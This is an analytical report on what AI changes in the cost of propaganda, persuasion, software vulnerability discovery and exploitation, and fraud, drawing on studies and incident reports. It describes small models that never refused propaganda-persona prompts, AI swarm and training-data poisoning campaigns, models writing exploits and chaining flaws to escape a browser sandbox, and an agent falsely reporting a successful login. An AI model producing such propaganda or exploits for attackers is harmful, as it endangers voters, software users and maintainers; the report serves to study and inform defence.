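DC Weekly posed as an American news site. In December 2023 the BBC and researchers at Clemson University exposed it as part of a Russian operation. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compares the site's output before and after it switched to AI, using 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. Until 20 September, the site copied stories almost word for word from a few sources, mainly the right-wing site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian broadcaster RT. After that it used OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite stories from Fox News and Russian state media with the slant the operators wanted. The operators accidentally published some of the model's notes, including one that named the model, which helped the researchers date the switch.

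With AI, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had in its busier period before the switch. If the AI had been free and the site's other costs had stayed the same, each article would have cost 58 per cent less. But Wack and colleagues had no information about the site's spending, and they could not rule out other changes at the same time. The articles also covered a wider range of topics. The operators also used AI to score possible source stories for importance, which is normally an editor's job.

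To test whether quality had suffered, the researchers showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten the site published before the switch and ten it published after. Both sets made readers considerably more likely to agree with an article's main claim. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was small and could have been due to chance. Readers found the site equally credible in both periods.

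The comparison was between AI-rewritten articles and older ones that the site had copied for free from professional partisan writers, not trolls. AI rewriting produced text that was about as persuasive and that an internet search could not trace to its source. The survey did not measure whether anyone would choose to read the site. Most of the site's articles were probably filler to make it look genuine. AI made this filler cheaper, but most of the site's influence came from the stories that spread, about a dozen carefully invented ones that made up a tiny share of its output. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of Congress, repeated one such story, which claimed that President Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts.

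Cheap filler also lets propagandists rebuild quickly. Within months of the BBC report, several similar sites had appeared, each posing as a news outlet from a different American city. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) examines CopyCop, a network of such sites that spreads pro-Russian stories, and again finds leaked prompts and repetitive text. Operators evidently publish a lot without reading it, which lets these mistakes through.

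### Propaganda personas on a laptop

To work without reviewers, a propagandist needs a model that stays in character. Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, tested this with four small models that run on a personal computer. He defined eight personas by their politics, tone and style, such as a sarcastic far-right one and an empathetic moderate one. Each model replied as each persona to 180 discussions from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. In half the tests the model answered the original post, and in the other half the comment that had persuaded the original poster.

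None of the 11,520 replies was a refusal. The typical score for staying in character was between 4.1 and 4.3 out of 5, and depended more on the persona than on the model. The far-left and far-right personas became more extreme when they had to answer a persuasive comment opposing their views. Depending on the model, 42 to 64 per cent of their output counted as extreme in replies to the original post, and 69 to 85 per cent in replies to that comment. Olejnik ran everything on a powerful laptop, so the only running cost was electricity.

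These scores don't measure how many of the replies a propagandist could use. One of the four small models that wrote the replies also awarded the scores. No person checked its judgement, and nobody tested whether the replies persuaded anyone. The models were also bad at following simple length instructions. Only 3 to 25 per cent of the replies to original posts came within a fifth of the 300 characters requested. If a propagandist rejected all the others, the usable share would be below Musser's break-even point, but few would be so strict, and a program could shorten the text. The experiment shows that a small operator can produce endless political argument in a consistent voice, but each exchange ended after one reply, so it provides little evidence about personas that have to last for months.

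Olejnik points out that the consistency can also help defenders, since real people vary more. In his summary of the study, *AI Propaganda Factories* (2025), he argues that serious operators will prefer to run models on their own machines because providers can detect and shut down campaigns that use hosted models.

### The cost of changing a mind

AI-written propaganda can persuade people who read it. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) cites an experiment in which articles by GPT-3 were nearly as persuasive as real covert propaganda. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) reviews later studies, including a large one in which a single AI message shifted people's views on policy by about 6 percentage points. In another, across three countries, the effects of short political conversations with AI partly lasted for over a month. Propagandists don't need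 an expensive model to get such results. Olejnik cites work by Hackenburg and colleagues in which a small open-weight model, given extra training in persuasion, matched or beat GPT-4o in several settings.

These studies pay people to read or talk. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimates the cost of persuading people who are free to ignore the message, by combining two experiments on over 10,000 Americans with real advertising prices. The experiments compared chatbots with videos made by people. In the first, a chatbot and a three-minute video each raised support by about 13 percentage points for letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower, in-state tuition fees, and about 5 points of the increase remained after five weeks. In the second, a newer chatbot was no more persuasive than campaign adverts of 30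 to 60 seconds.

Chen and colleagues then spent $199.74 on Meta adverts that invited people to talk to the chatbot, and got 55 conversations. Each conversation cost $3.68, of which 5 cents was for running the model. If one conversation in 20 has a lasting effect, persuading one voter costs $74. Paying people a dollar to talk reduced this to $53, and using a panel of paid survey participants reduced it to $48. The researchers estimated that video adverts cost $100 per persuaded voter.

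A free model would lower the $74 only to about $73. Getting someone's attention costs 70 times as much as the conversation, so further cuts in AI prices would make almost no difference.

The $100 estimate for adverts is much less certain than it looks. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of the adverts' effect in the experiment would remain in real life, where people aren't told to watch carefully. The median answer was 14 per cent, but the calculation uses the lowest, 1 per cent. Using the median, adverts cost about $7 per persuaded voter. The calculation also assumes that the chatbot would be just as effective outside the experiment. If it lost half its effect, its cost would double, to between $96 and $148. The study therefore gives little reason to think that AI conversations are cheaper per changed mind than ordinary political adverts.

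Adverts also reach more people. Chen and colleagues estimate that talking to the whole American survey panel would win 5,500 votes, and showing the Meta advert to half of American adults would win 57,000. YouTube predicted that a month of video adverts would reach 42 million people, enough for about 21,000 votes.

No comparable figure exists for troll farms, and it could be very high. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) cites research on the Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter campaign. One per cent of users saw 70 per cent of its content, and the researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or voter turnout. If a campaign persuades nobody, cheaper writers only reduce the money wasted on it. Schroeder and colleagues caution that the agency also wanted to spread doubt and distrust, so it may have achieved something even if it didn't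 shift opinions.

### Who sees AI propaganda

OpenAI's investigation of the Rybar network found that a user had generated seven tweets from a single prompt, six of which appeared on different X accounts. The texts were of similar quality, so this was close to a natural experiment. The most popular tweet got over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least popular got 57 views on an account with 827. That is a 2,600-fold difference in views, whereas Musser's figures suggest that a human-machine team reduces the cost of a post less than fourfold.

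Most of the AI-assisted campaigns that OpenAI described in 2026 reached few people. OpenAI rates them on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1, for activity that stays within one platform, to 6. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes the Chinese campaigns in the table.

| Campaign | Audience | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Two Chinese campaigns on US technology policy | Little or no engagement with most posts | 1 |
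| Fake research institute, from Russia | Few views of most posts; Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers | Low 3 |
| Rybar's content farm | Many accounts with tens of thousands of followers | High 3 |
| Pro-Russian campaign in Africa | About 3,000 followers on its largest known page; articles on African news sites | Low 4 |
| Russian-run campaign about a court case in Argentina | A few hundred followers per page; articles on regional news sites | Low 4 |

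The two highest-rated campaigns did badly on social media but got their articles onto existing news sites. In Africa, many of these appeared under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, an academic who does not seem to exist. A propagandist who can get past an editor reaches the outlet's existing audience, which makes good writing more valuable. Good writing used to be hard to supply. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* describes how fake journalists run by Russian military intelligence copied from one another until an editor noticed. AI can avoid this copying by writing a new article each time.

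OpenAI sees only campaigns that use its models, which more careful operators may avoid. One user it banned was connected to Chinese law enforcement and had asked ChatGPT to edit reports on what the user called "cyber special operations". The operations involved hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on the operators' own computers. So a large, well-funded operation had adopted AI but kept its workforce. Some of its social media posts had little visible effect, but it also forged documents and impersonated US officials to intimidate critics.

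A few fabrications do reach a mass audience. RFE/RL's *Kremlin-Backed Disinformation Unit Tied To Zelenskyy Dubai Apartment Hoax* links the Social Design Agency to a fake news video, viewed millions of times, claiming that Zelenskyy had bought his mother a $3.2 million apartment. Like the yacht story, it was a single striking lie that a propagandist could have afforded just as easily with a human writer.

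### Whether AI personas could build their own audience

Schroeder and colleagues think AI could overcome the limits that held back the Internet Research Agency. They describe "swarms" of AI-controlled accounts that remember past conversations, coordinate with one another and adjust to people's reactions. Such accounts could join a community, win followers, test many versions of a message and publicly agree with one another. People often judge what is normal by what others seem to think, so an invented majority might persuade them when a single post would not.

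If this works, AI would replace the most expensive part of a troll's job. The American department's payroll suggests that its staff spent more effort on building audiences than on writing. A persona that sends 200 replies a day, each with 4,000 tokens of context, would cost 8 cents a day at $0.10 per million tokens, so 1,000 personas would cost $80 a day. A Cyber Front Z employee cost at least $14 a day. The propagandist would still need 1,000 accounts that platforms don't detect, and people who want to follow them.

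Volume might also matter because people are more likely to believe a claim they have seen before (the illusory truth effect). Propagandists have long exploited this by posting identical text from many accounts, and *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* considers what happens when AI rewords the message each time. In *Generative Propaganda*, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) interviewed people in Taiwan and India and found that AI helped propagandists work across languages and formats and avoid detection. Those fighting propaganda in Taiwan worried less about individual lies than about campaigns that made certain views look more common than they were.

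The strongest objection is that attention doesn't grow with the supply of posts. If every propagandist runs thousands of personas, each post will get fewer readers, and people may retreat to private groups or to sources they already trust. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that this could limit the damage. It could also give more influence to celebrities and politicians, whose audiences are already large. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which studies Mali and Ethiopia, says models may be less convincing in languages with little training data. It describes the full capabilities of swarms as "emerging rather than entrenched" in October 2026.

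Propagandists can avoid having to create accounts and attract followers by using accounts that already have an audience. *Puppets or partners?* (Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues, 2026) describes "cyborg propaganda", in which supporters post AI-written messages from their own accounts, each worded to suit the person posting it. LogiVote, a product for running such campaigns, has had clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal. Friends who see the messages know that a real person posted them. However, supporters have to agree to take part, and many of their friends may already share their views.

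Some campaigns don't need a human audience. Schroeder and colleagues point to the pro-Kremlin Pravda network, which repeats the same articles across hundreds of sites that few people visit. Its operators seem to want AI developers' software to collect the articles so that future models learn from them. Harassment campaigns need only one reader, such as a journalist or dissident who has to check their messages for work. An abusive post succeeds if that person sees it, so a harasser's cost per success is much closer to the cost per post than it is for a propagandist trying to sway an election. Cheaper writing therefore saves the harasser more.

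## Software vulnerabilities: AI compared with human specialists

Troll-farm employees earn so little that replacing them with AI saves well under a dollar per post. Specialists who find flaws in software can earn over $100,000 a year, so an attacker who replaces them could save far more. The amount is hard to estimate because the word "bug" covers products that cost anything from a few dollars to several million.

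### Four products with different prices

A candidate report becomes a validated vulnerability once someone confirms that the flaw is real. A working exploit uses the flaw, for example to read a private file. Phones and browsers have several layers of protection, so an attacker usually needs a chain of exploits to get through all of them. The chain usually also has to work reliably on real devices without alerting the owner.

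Unchecked reports of possible vulnerabilities are worth almost nothing. Software makers pay rewards, called bug bounties, for validated vulnerabilities. These range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Pesoli and colleagues report that Google's bounty programme paid out more than $17 million in 2025, over 40 per cent more than the year before.

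Chains cost far more. In 2024, Crowdfense offered $5 million to $7 million for the iPhone, up to $5 million for Android and up to $3 million for Chrome. Apple raised its own top reward to $2 million in 2025, according to *What Is a Bug Worth?*, an anonymous guide to the market. The final customer wants access to someone's data, and the guide cites a US indictment of i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, that put the price of this at $10,000 to $75,000 per email account. At those prices, a buyer who paid $5 million for a chain would have to break into 67 to 500 accounts to recover the money.

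### The cost of a validated vulnerability

The cost model from Pesoli and colleagues, which counts checking as well as computing, reduces to a short formula. Suppose N reports cost G to generate, each takes h hours to check at an hourly wage of w, and a share s turn out to be real. Each validated vulnerability then costs

G / (N × s) + (h × w) / s

The first term is the cost of computing and the second is the cost of checking.

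Firefox is the best public case for this comparison. In early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, searched nearly 6,000 files of the browser's code. Over two weeks Anthropic sent 112 reports to Mozilla, which makes Firefox. The reports included 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of which Mozilla rated high severity.

Anthropic did not say what the search cost, but it reported spending about $4,000 afterwards on trying to exploit the flaws. If the search also cost $4,000, and a specialist on $100 an hour took two hours to check each report, the total would be $26,400, or $1,200 per validated vulnerability. The $4,000 search cost is a guess, but it is consistent with Anthropic's remark that finding a flaw was about ten times cheaper than exploiting one. The exploits cost $2,000 each, so finding 22 flaws at a tenth of that price would cost $4,400.

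Checking accounts for 85 per cent of the $1,200 cost. A free model would lower the total only to $1,018, whereas halving the checking time would lower it to $691. Pesoli and colleagues tried a range of assumptions about computing costs, wages and checking times, which gave totals between $482 and $3,455.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) says that all 112 reports, including the 90 that did not count as vulnerabilities, described real errors, which a standard tool for detecting memory faults had confirmed. Mozilla fixed more than 100 of them, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026). Mozilla had asked Anthropic to send everything in bulk, including crashes that might have nothing to do with security, so the 20 per cent success rate is partly a result of that request. An attacker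 could let software confirm the crashes and pay a person only to judge which ones were useful. If that took 15 minutes per report, the cost would fall to $309.

Later results suggest that checkers now waste less time on false reports. In April 2026, Anthropic announced a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and gave it only to selected organisations. Security firms then checked 1,752 possible flaws in open-source software that the model had rated high or critical severity. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that 90.6 per cent were real and 62.4 per cent were as serious as the model had estimated, or nearly so. At $200 per check, each real flaw would cost $221 to confirm and each serious one $320, compared with $1,018 per vulnerability in the Firefox example.

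At $1,200 per flaw, AI is cheaper unless a specialist paid $100 an hour can find and confirm a new Firefox flaw within 12 hours. Nobody has published how long this takes on average, but 12 hours seems unlikely for one of the world's most thoroughly tested programs. The 14 high-severity flaws that AI found in two weeks equal almost a fifth of the number Mozilla fixed in all of 2025.

### From a flaw to a working exploit

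When Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to exploit the flaws it had found, only two of several hundred attempts worked. Both worked only because the researchers had turned off some of Firefox's protections, including the sandbox, which stops a compromised web page from reaching the rest of the computer. In the example, an attacker who also had to find and check the flaws would have spent $30,400, or $15,200 per exploit, and could not have used either exploit against an ordinary Firefox user.

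A month later, Carlini and colleagues repeated the test with Mythos Preview and got 181 working exploits. They did not publish the cost. Even if the whole test cost ten times as much as before, each exploit would have cost $221 instead of $2,000. These exploits also attacked only the browser's JavaScript engine.

The clearest comparison with human labour comes from Linux. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known flaws that Linux's developers had already fixed. The model picked 40 that looked exploitable and succeeded in exploiting more than half of them. The two exploits described in detail cost under $1,000 and under $2,000, and each took a day or less. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each working exploit would cost at most $2,000 to $4,000. According to the 2017 finding, specialists need about three weeks, which would cost $12,000 at $100 an hour.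 On these figures, AI cost at most a third as much as specialists for this task, although the estimate is based on the prices of only two exploits.

Those two exploits give full control of a computer to someone who already has an ordinary account on it, so a remote attacker would first need a way in. Mythos Preview found Linux flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but after several thousand scans it had not managed to exploit any of them, because other protections blocked it. It did break in over the network to FreeBSD, another operating system, where the usual protections did not apply to the faulty code.

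The model also combined four flaws to escape a browser's sandbox. Carlini and colleagues give no cost for this exploit, the most expensive of the four products, so AI's cost is least certain there.

### AI agents compared with hired testers

Most attackers need a way into a particular network, and they can often exploit an old server or a weak password instead of a new flaw in Firefox or Linux. Companies hire penetration testers to look for such weaknesses before criminals do. For *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), Lin, Jones and colleagues paid ten testers $2,000 each to examine a university network of about 8,000 machines for around ten hours. They also tested several AI agents, including two versions of their own system, ARTEMIS.

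The version of ARTEMIS that beat nine of the ten people, placing second overall, cost $59 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. The $18-an-hour version outscored only five of the ten. The study's summary mentions both the win over nine people and the $18 cost, but they describe different versions.

The following table shows the cost per valid finding, calculated from the study's data. The $60 hourly rate is an average American salary divided by working hours, without overheads.

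| | Valid findings in ten hours | Share of reports that were valid | Cost for ten hours | Cost per valid finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS, cheaper version | 6 | 55% | $182 | $30 |
| ARTEMIS, stronger version | 9 | 82% | $590 | $66 |
| Average tester at $60 an hour | 6.9 | 97% | $600 | $87 |
| Average tester at the study's fee | 6.9 | 97% | $2,000 | $290 |

These figures leave out the cost of checking AI's reports. If the checker is paid $60 an hour and the human testers' reports need no checking, the cheaper version of ARTEMIS loses its cost advantage over salaried testers when checking takes 31 minutes per report. The stronger version loses it at 18 minutes. An attacker may need less time. For example, ARTEMIS sometimes reported that a default password had worked when the site had sent it back to the login page, an error anyone with a browser could spot in seconds.

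People and AI also missed different vulnerabilities. Eight of the ten testers found a serious flaw that ARTEMIS missed because it had trouble using a graphical interface. ARTEMIS broke into an old server that the testers had given up on because its page wouldn't load in their browsers.

The study probably understates what current agents can do, since it used models from 2025. But the agents also did not face one of an attacker's main problems, because the university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. A real attacker might have had to start again after being detected.

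More recent claims are larger but harder to check. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said in 2026 that the latest models had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks. Epoch AI cautions that such claims do not show how much of the improvement came from the newest model, because earlier ones might have found some of the same flaws.

### Very low AI prices

Some published figures make AI look even cheaper than this. In a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, seven teams' AI systems searched 54 million lines of code. They found 54 of the 63 flaws the organisers had planted and fixed 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task.

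DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* explains that the $152 per task is the cost of one success, which could be proof that a flaw existed, a fix, an assessment of someone else's report or a bundle of these. One flaw could therefore account for several successes, by the same team or by different teams. The total cost was $359,000, or about $5,000 for each of the 72 different flaws. A single team would presumably have paid less per flaw, because it would not have duplicated other teams' work. Only $82,000 of the total went on language models, and neither figure includes the engineers' time to build the systems.

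The cost of a successful run can also understate the cost of finding a flaw. In OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash a machine remotely. The successful run cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues note that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The full search took a thousand runs, cost just under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. If "several dozen" means 24 to 48, Pesoli and colleagues calculate that the average cost per finding was at most $417 to $833, excluding human checking. A similar search of FFmpeg, which many video services use, cost about $10,000 for several hundred runs.

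The lowest price comes from *The falling cost of a hack*, by Xint, a company that sells AI security testing. Xint tested seven publicly available models on one critical flaw in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Eight months earlier, the best model had run for 25 hours, at a cost of $350, without finding the flaw. A model found it for $43 in July 2026, and another run in September took 13 minutes and cost $4.24.

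The $4.24 covered finding the flaw, not exploiting it, and the testers already knew the flaw was there. Pesoli and colleagues argue that such tests are a poor guide to the cost of discovery, because much of that cost goes on searching code that turns out to be sound. Even so, a thousand runs at $4.24 would cost only $4,240, about a fifth of what Anthropic spent on OpenBSD. Xint's figure is reasonable evidence that searching is becoming much cheaper, though it doesn't show that anyone can find a Chrome flaw for a few dollars.

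Attackers also sometimes know roughly where to look. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer who heard only a rumour about a flaw in some open-source software and whose AI agents found it before the fix was public. Maintainers often discuss a flaw privately for days or weeks before releasing the fix, and a leak that was once too vague to be useful may now be enough for an attacker to find the flaw.

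### Why a market price is not a production cost

If AI can find flaws for a few hundred dollars each, finding them would account for very little of the $5 million price of a chain. Even at $1,200 each, four flaws would cost less than $5,000 to find, about a thousandth of the price. Flaws in the iPhone are probably much harder to find than those in Firefox, but at $50,000 each, four would still account for only 4 per cent.

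The rest of the price has to cover failed projects, such as an exploit that does not work on the target's devices. Pesoli and colleagues say that legal risk and the availability of alternatives also affect the price, along with scarcity and exclusivity. Apple can offer less than a broker partly because a researcher who sells to Apple takes little legal risk and doesn't have to keep the flaw secret for years.

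The prices brokers pay for exploits rose before AI could have had much effect on them. ForkLog reports that Zerodium, once the best-known broker, paid at most about $2.5 million until Crowdfense entered the market with more money. Faster updates from Apple and Google had also shortened the useful life of an exploit. ForkLog lists Crowdfense's top offers as $7 million for iPhone exploits and $5 million for Android exploits, the same as in 2024.

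Public evidence from 2026 is too thin to show whether AI has moved these prices. *Introducing the Half-Day* (d'Antoine, 2026) reports that people who work in the market are intensely debating its future. *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*, published by AISLE, a company that sells AI tools for finding flaws, argues that better tools have never made the hardest flaws cheap, because buyers pay more for whatever the tools still miss. *Пока разработчики не знают, хакеры уже торгуются. Внутри рынка 0-day* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian report on the underground market, says criminals were still trading in zero-days in December. They would have little reason to buy exploits if AI could already produce any exploit on demand.

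AI could also lower the price of each exploit without making long-term access cheaper. Suppose defenders use AI to find flaws sooner, so that an exploit lasts 6 months instead of 24. A government that wants to monitor phones for two years would then have to buy four exploits instead of one. It would save money only if the price of each exploit fell by more than three quarters.

AI has had a clearer effect at the cheap end of the vulnerability market. Google has changed its bug bounties for Android and Chrome to favour the kinds of report it finds most useful, and other bounty programmes have stopped accepting reports.

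### The first criminal zero-day linked to AI

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) described the first zero-day exploit that Google believed an attacker had developed with AI. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular open-source tool for managing computers over the web. Well-known criminal groups had planned to use it against many targets at once.

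Google had "high confidence" that an AI model had helped find and exploit the flaw, though it did not think the model was its own Gemini. The script had the tidy layout and textbook explanations typical of AI-written code, and it included a severity score that the AI had apparently made up. This is strong evidence that AI wrote the script but weaker evidence that it discovered the flaw, since a person could have found the flaw and asked a model for the code. The type of flaw gives some support to the view that AI helped find it. The developer had built in an exception that contradicted the tool's own login rules. Traditional scanners look for crashes and tend to miss such errors, which language models are better at noticing.

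The exploit was less valuable than those brokers buy. It worked only for someone with a valid username and password, so the criminals would have had to steal or buy those for every target. The criminals' mistakes in setting it up probably interfered with it too, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026). Google told the tool's developer about the flaw, and the developer fixed it. Google thinks it may have stopped the campaign before it began.

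Nobody outside the group knows what the exploit cost. The case shows that criminals considered AI worth using for this work by early 2026, but not that AI was cheaper than hiring a specialist. The group may not have found one willing to work for them.

### How AI reports overload maintainers

Many maintainers of open-source software are unpaid volunteers. Someone who sends them an AI-generated report may have spent almost nothing on it, but the maintainer has to work out whether it is true. According to Pesoli and colleagues, the maintainer may have to trace unfamiliar code, check whether an outsider could control the relevant input, find out which versions are affected and try to reproduce the problem. Checking a false report can take as long as checking a true one.

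Bug bounties can make it profitable to send mostly false vulnerability reports. Suppose a report costs $2 to generate and a project pays $500 for each real flaw. The sender profits as long as more than one report in 250 is real. If a maintainer spends an hour on each report, the project could spend nearly 250 hours to learn about one flaw. At $100 an hour, that review would cost the project nearly $25,000, and the sender would pay none of it.

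The maintainers of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, ended their bounty programme in January 2026 because of such reports. In April HackerOne, the largest bounty platform, stopped accepting submissions to a programme that covered much of the internet's open-source software. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU's institutions, describes both cases in *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery*. It also gives figures for XBOW, an AI system that topped HackerOne's American rankings in the first half of 2025. XBOW submitted nearly 1,060 reports, and the recipients had confirmed and resolved 130 of them, or 12 per cent. Some of the rest may have been real flaws still waiting for a fix.

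Accurate reports can also strain maintainers. By late May 2026, Anthropic had told maintainers about an estimated 530 high- or critical-severity flaws found with Mythos Preview, and maintainers had fixed 75. Many of the reports were recent, and Anthropic expected more fixes soon. It had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws. Serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked the company to slow down. In August, the company announced a $35 million fund for open-source security in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026).

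False reports help attackers even when the attackers did not send them. Time maintainers spend on imaginary flaws delays fixes for real ones. If a project closes its bounty programme to stop the false reports, honest researchers lose a reason to report what they find, and brokers' offers become more attractive by comparison.

### Whether cheap discovery favours attackers or defenders

Defenders have to check each report, then write, test and install a fix for every real flaw, while an attacker can ignore failures and needs only one flaw that works. CERT-EU says that companies typically take 30 to 60 days to install fixes. It also cites a Google estimate that attackers now start using a newly disclosed flaw an average of seven days before the fix comes out, compared with 63 days after it in 2018. That estimate appeared before Mythos Preview was available to anyone outside Anthropic, so the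 strongest models can't have caused the change.

Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, expect attackers to benefit more than defenders in the short term, because AI agents have sharply reduced the skill needed to attack a system and defence was already more expensive than offence. They accept that the same technology may eventually make good security affordable for more organisations.

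Carlini and colleagues are more optimistic about the long term, though they expect a difficult transition. They compare language models to fuzzers, programs that feed software random input until it crashes. Fuzzers did help attackers, as many people had feared, but developers now use them routinely and software is safer as a result. Developers can search their code before they release it, and fixing a flaw stops every attacker from using it. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found in a single version of Firefox.

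The more flaws defenders fix first, the more an attacker has to spend to find one that still works. If developers have already fixed a share d of the flaws that an attacker is likely to find, the attacker has to find 1/(1 − d) flaws, on average, to get a working one. At $1,200 per flaw, a working one costs $12,000 if developers have fixed 90 per cent and $120,000 if they have fixed 99 per cent. If AI then makes discovery ten times cheaper for attackers, the cost at 99 per cent falls to $12,000, and defenders have to fix a larger share to bring it back to $120,000.

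This calculation assumes that attackers and defenders search the same pool of flaws. If they use similar models, they will probably find many of the same flaws, and the defenders' fixes will do a lot of good. If attackers use different tools, they may find flaws that the defenders missed. In the study by Lin and colleagues, most of the flaws were each found by only one or two of the ten testers, which suggests that the findings of people who search the same network overlap less than one might expect. AISLE says the same of automated tools, but it sells one and would benefit if customers bought several.

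A new flaw is also useful only if it is the cheapest way in. Pesoli and colleagues cite Verizon's 2025 figures, in which attackers got in through a software vulnerability in 20 per cent of breaches, stolen login details in 22 per cent and phishing in 16 per cent. Many of the vulnerabilities were old ones the victims had not fixed. A criminal who can buy a working password for a few dollars has no reason to spend $1,200 on a new flaw, and cheaper phishing makes new flaws even less attractive.

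Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI was measurably speeding up the discovery and exploitation of flaws. *Google: AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the flaws AI finds are more likely than others to let an attacker run programs on someone else's machine. This may be partly because companies point their models at the most dangerous code first. In October 2026, flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, led some operators in Europe to take their sites offline, according to EconoTimes' *AI Speeds Software Bug Discovery, Narrowing Defenders’ Patch Window* (2026).

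Some defenders can fix flaws much faster than others. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a security tool for businesses, its customers used it to fix more than 2,100 flaws, while volunteers had fixed only 75 of the serious ones reported to them. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to the businesses fixing their own code. Companies that depend on other people's software have to wait for a fix and then install it, and many small companies install fixes late. If the software's maker has closed or no longer supports the product, no fix will come, and making flaws cheaper to find can help only attackers.

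## Checking the estimate against what attackers actually do

If AI has become the cheaper way to commit a crime, criminals should be switching to it, and the switch should affect whom they hire, what they charge and whom they attack. An analyst can therefore treat a cost estimate as a prediction, ideally writing down what should change, and when, before looking at the evidence. For example, the estimate for conversation scams implies that operators had little reason to replace a $15-a-day worker until a good enough model cost less than about $2.50 per million tokens, so an earlier fall in recruitment would need another explanation.

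### Signs of substitution

| Sign | What to count | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer workers hired | Job adverts; payrolls from leaks and raids | Police raids, lower profits |
| More attacks per group | Targets and victims per member | Better tools that don't use AI |
| New languages and smaller targets | Victims by country; average loss | New recruits who speak the language; banks blocking large payments |
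| Falling prices for criminal services | Prices and number of sales | Fewer customers |

Comparing jobs within one operation is a more reliable way to detect AI's effect than counting its total staff, because a raid affects workers in every job. In a scam compound, AI should reduce adverts for people who hold the early conversations before it reduces adverts for the senior staff who extract the money. In a troll farm, AI should replace writers before it replaces the people who manage accounts.

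Prices are hard to interpret without sales figures. If AI makes phishing kits cheaper to produce, their price should fall and sales should rise. If customers use AI instead of hiring programmers, the programmers' rates and workload should both fall.

### What the official figures can show

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, according to PPC Land, with losses of $20.877 billion, 26 per cent more than in 2024. Complaints rose by 17 per cent, from the 859,532 reported in Security Boulevard's *Cyber Fraud Cost Americans $17 Billion in 2025, AI Scams Make List* (2026). For the first time, the FBI also counted complaints that mentioned AI, and found 22,364, with losses of $893 million, about 4 per cent of all reported losses.

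The 4 per cent depends on what victims report, so it isn't AI's share of fraud. Victims can report AI only if they notice it, which is easier with a cloned voice than with a well-written message. Others may mention AI for a different reason, for example because the scam was a fake investment in an AI company. The FBI said the figure might be too low, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. The growth in total losses doesn't reveal AI's share either. Even if the whole $893 million was new in 2025, all other losses grew by about 21 per cent, and nobody knows how much of that growth involved AI that victims didn't notice.

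Losses averaged about $39,900 in complaints that mentioned AI, almost twice the overall average of $20,700. Investment scams, which usually aim for large deposits, made up $632 million of the $893 million lost in the AI complaints, so the higher average may not be evidence against a move to smaller targets.

British figures fit the prediction of smaller targets better. Payment Expert (2026) reports that UK Finance, a trade body for banks, recorded 4.06 million cases of fraud in 2025, up 11 per cent. Losses from unauthorised payments, mostly card fraud, fell by 5 per cent to £703.4 million, while losses from payments that victims were tricked into making rose by 19 per cent to £576.4 million. Losses totalled about £1.28 billion, 9 per cent more than the £1.17 billion that Which?'s *Fraud losses hit £1.17bn for second year running* gives for 2024. However, the percentage changes imply a higher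 total for 2024, which would make the rise only 4 to 5 per cent.

More cases do not necessarily mean more victims, because UK Finance (2026) counts each defrauded card or account as a case. A thief who already has a card number doesn't need to write or talk to anyone, so AI is not an obvious cause of more card fraud. It is a more plausible cause of the 40 per cent rise in losses from investment scams. Tennant, in *UK fraud losses close to £1.3bn, reveals new report*, attributes the growth of fraud largely to AI but does not measure AI's contribution.

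A more recent figure comes from open banking, in which customers pay directly from their bank accounts through other companies' apps. Open Banking Limited's *Open Banking Payments and Fraud Monitor June edition 2026* (2026) found that the average loss per fraud case fell to £676 in the first quarter of 2026, while cases became more frequent. Firms said fraud was becoming more sophisticated but not changing fundamentally.

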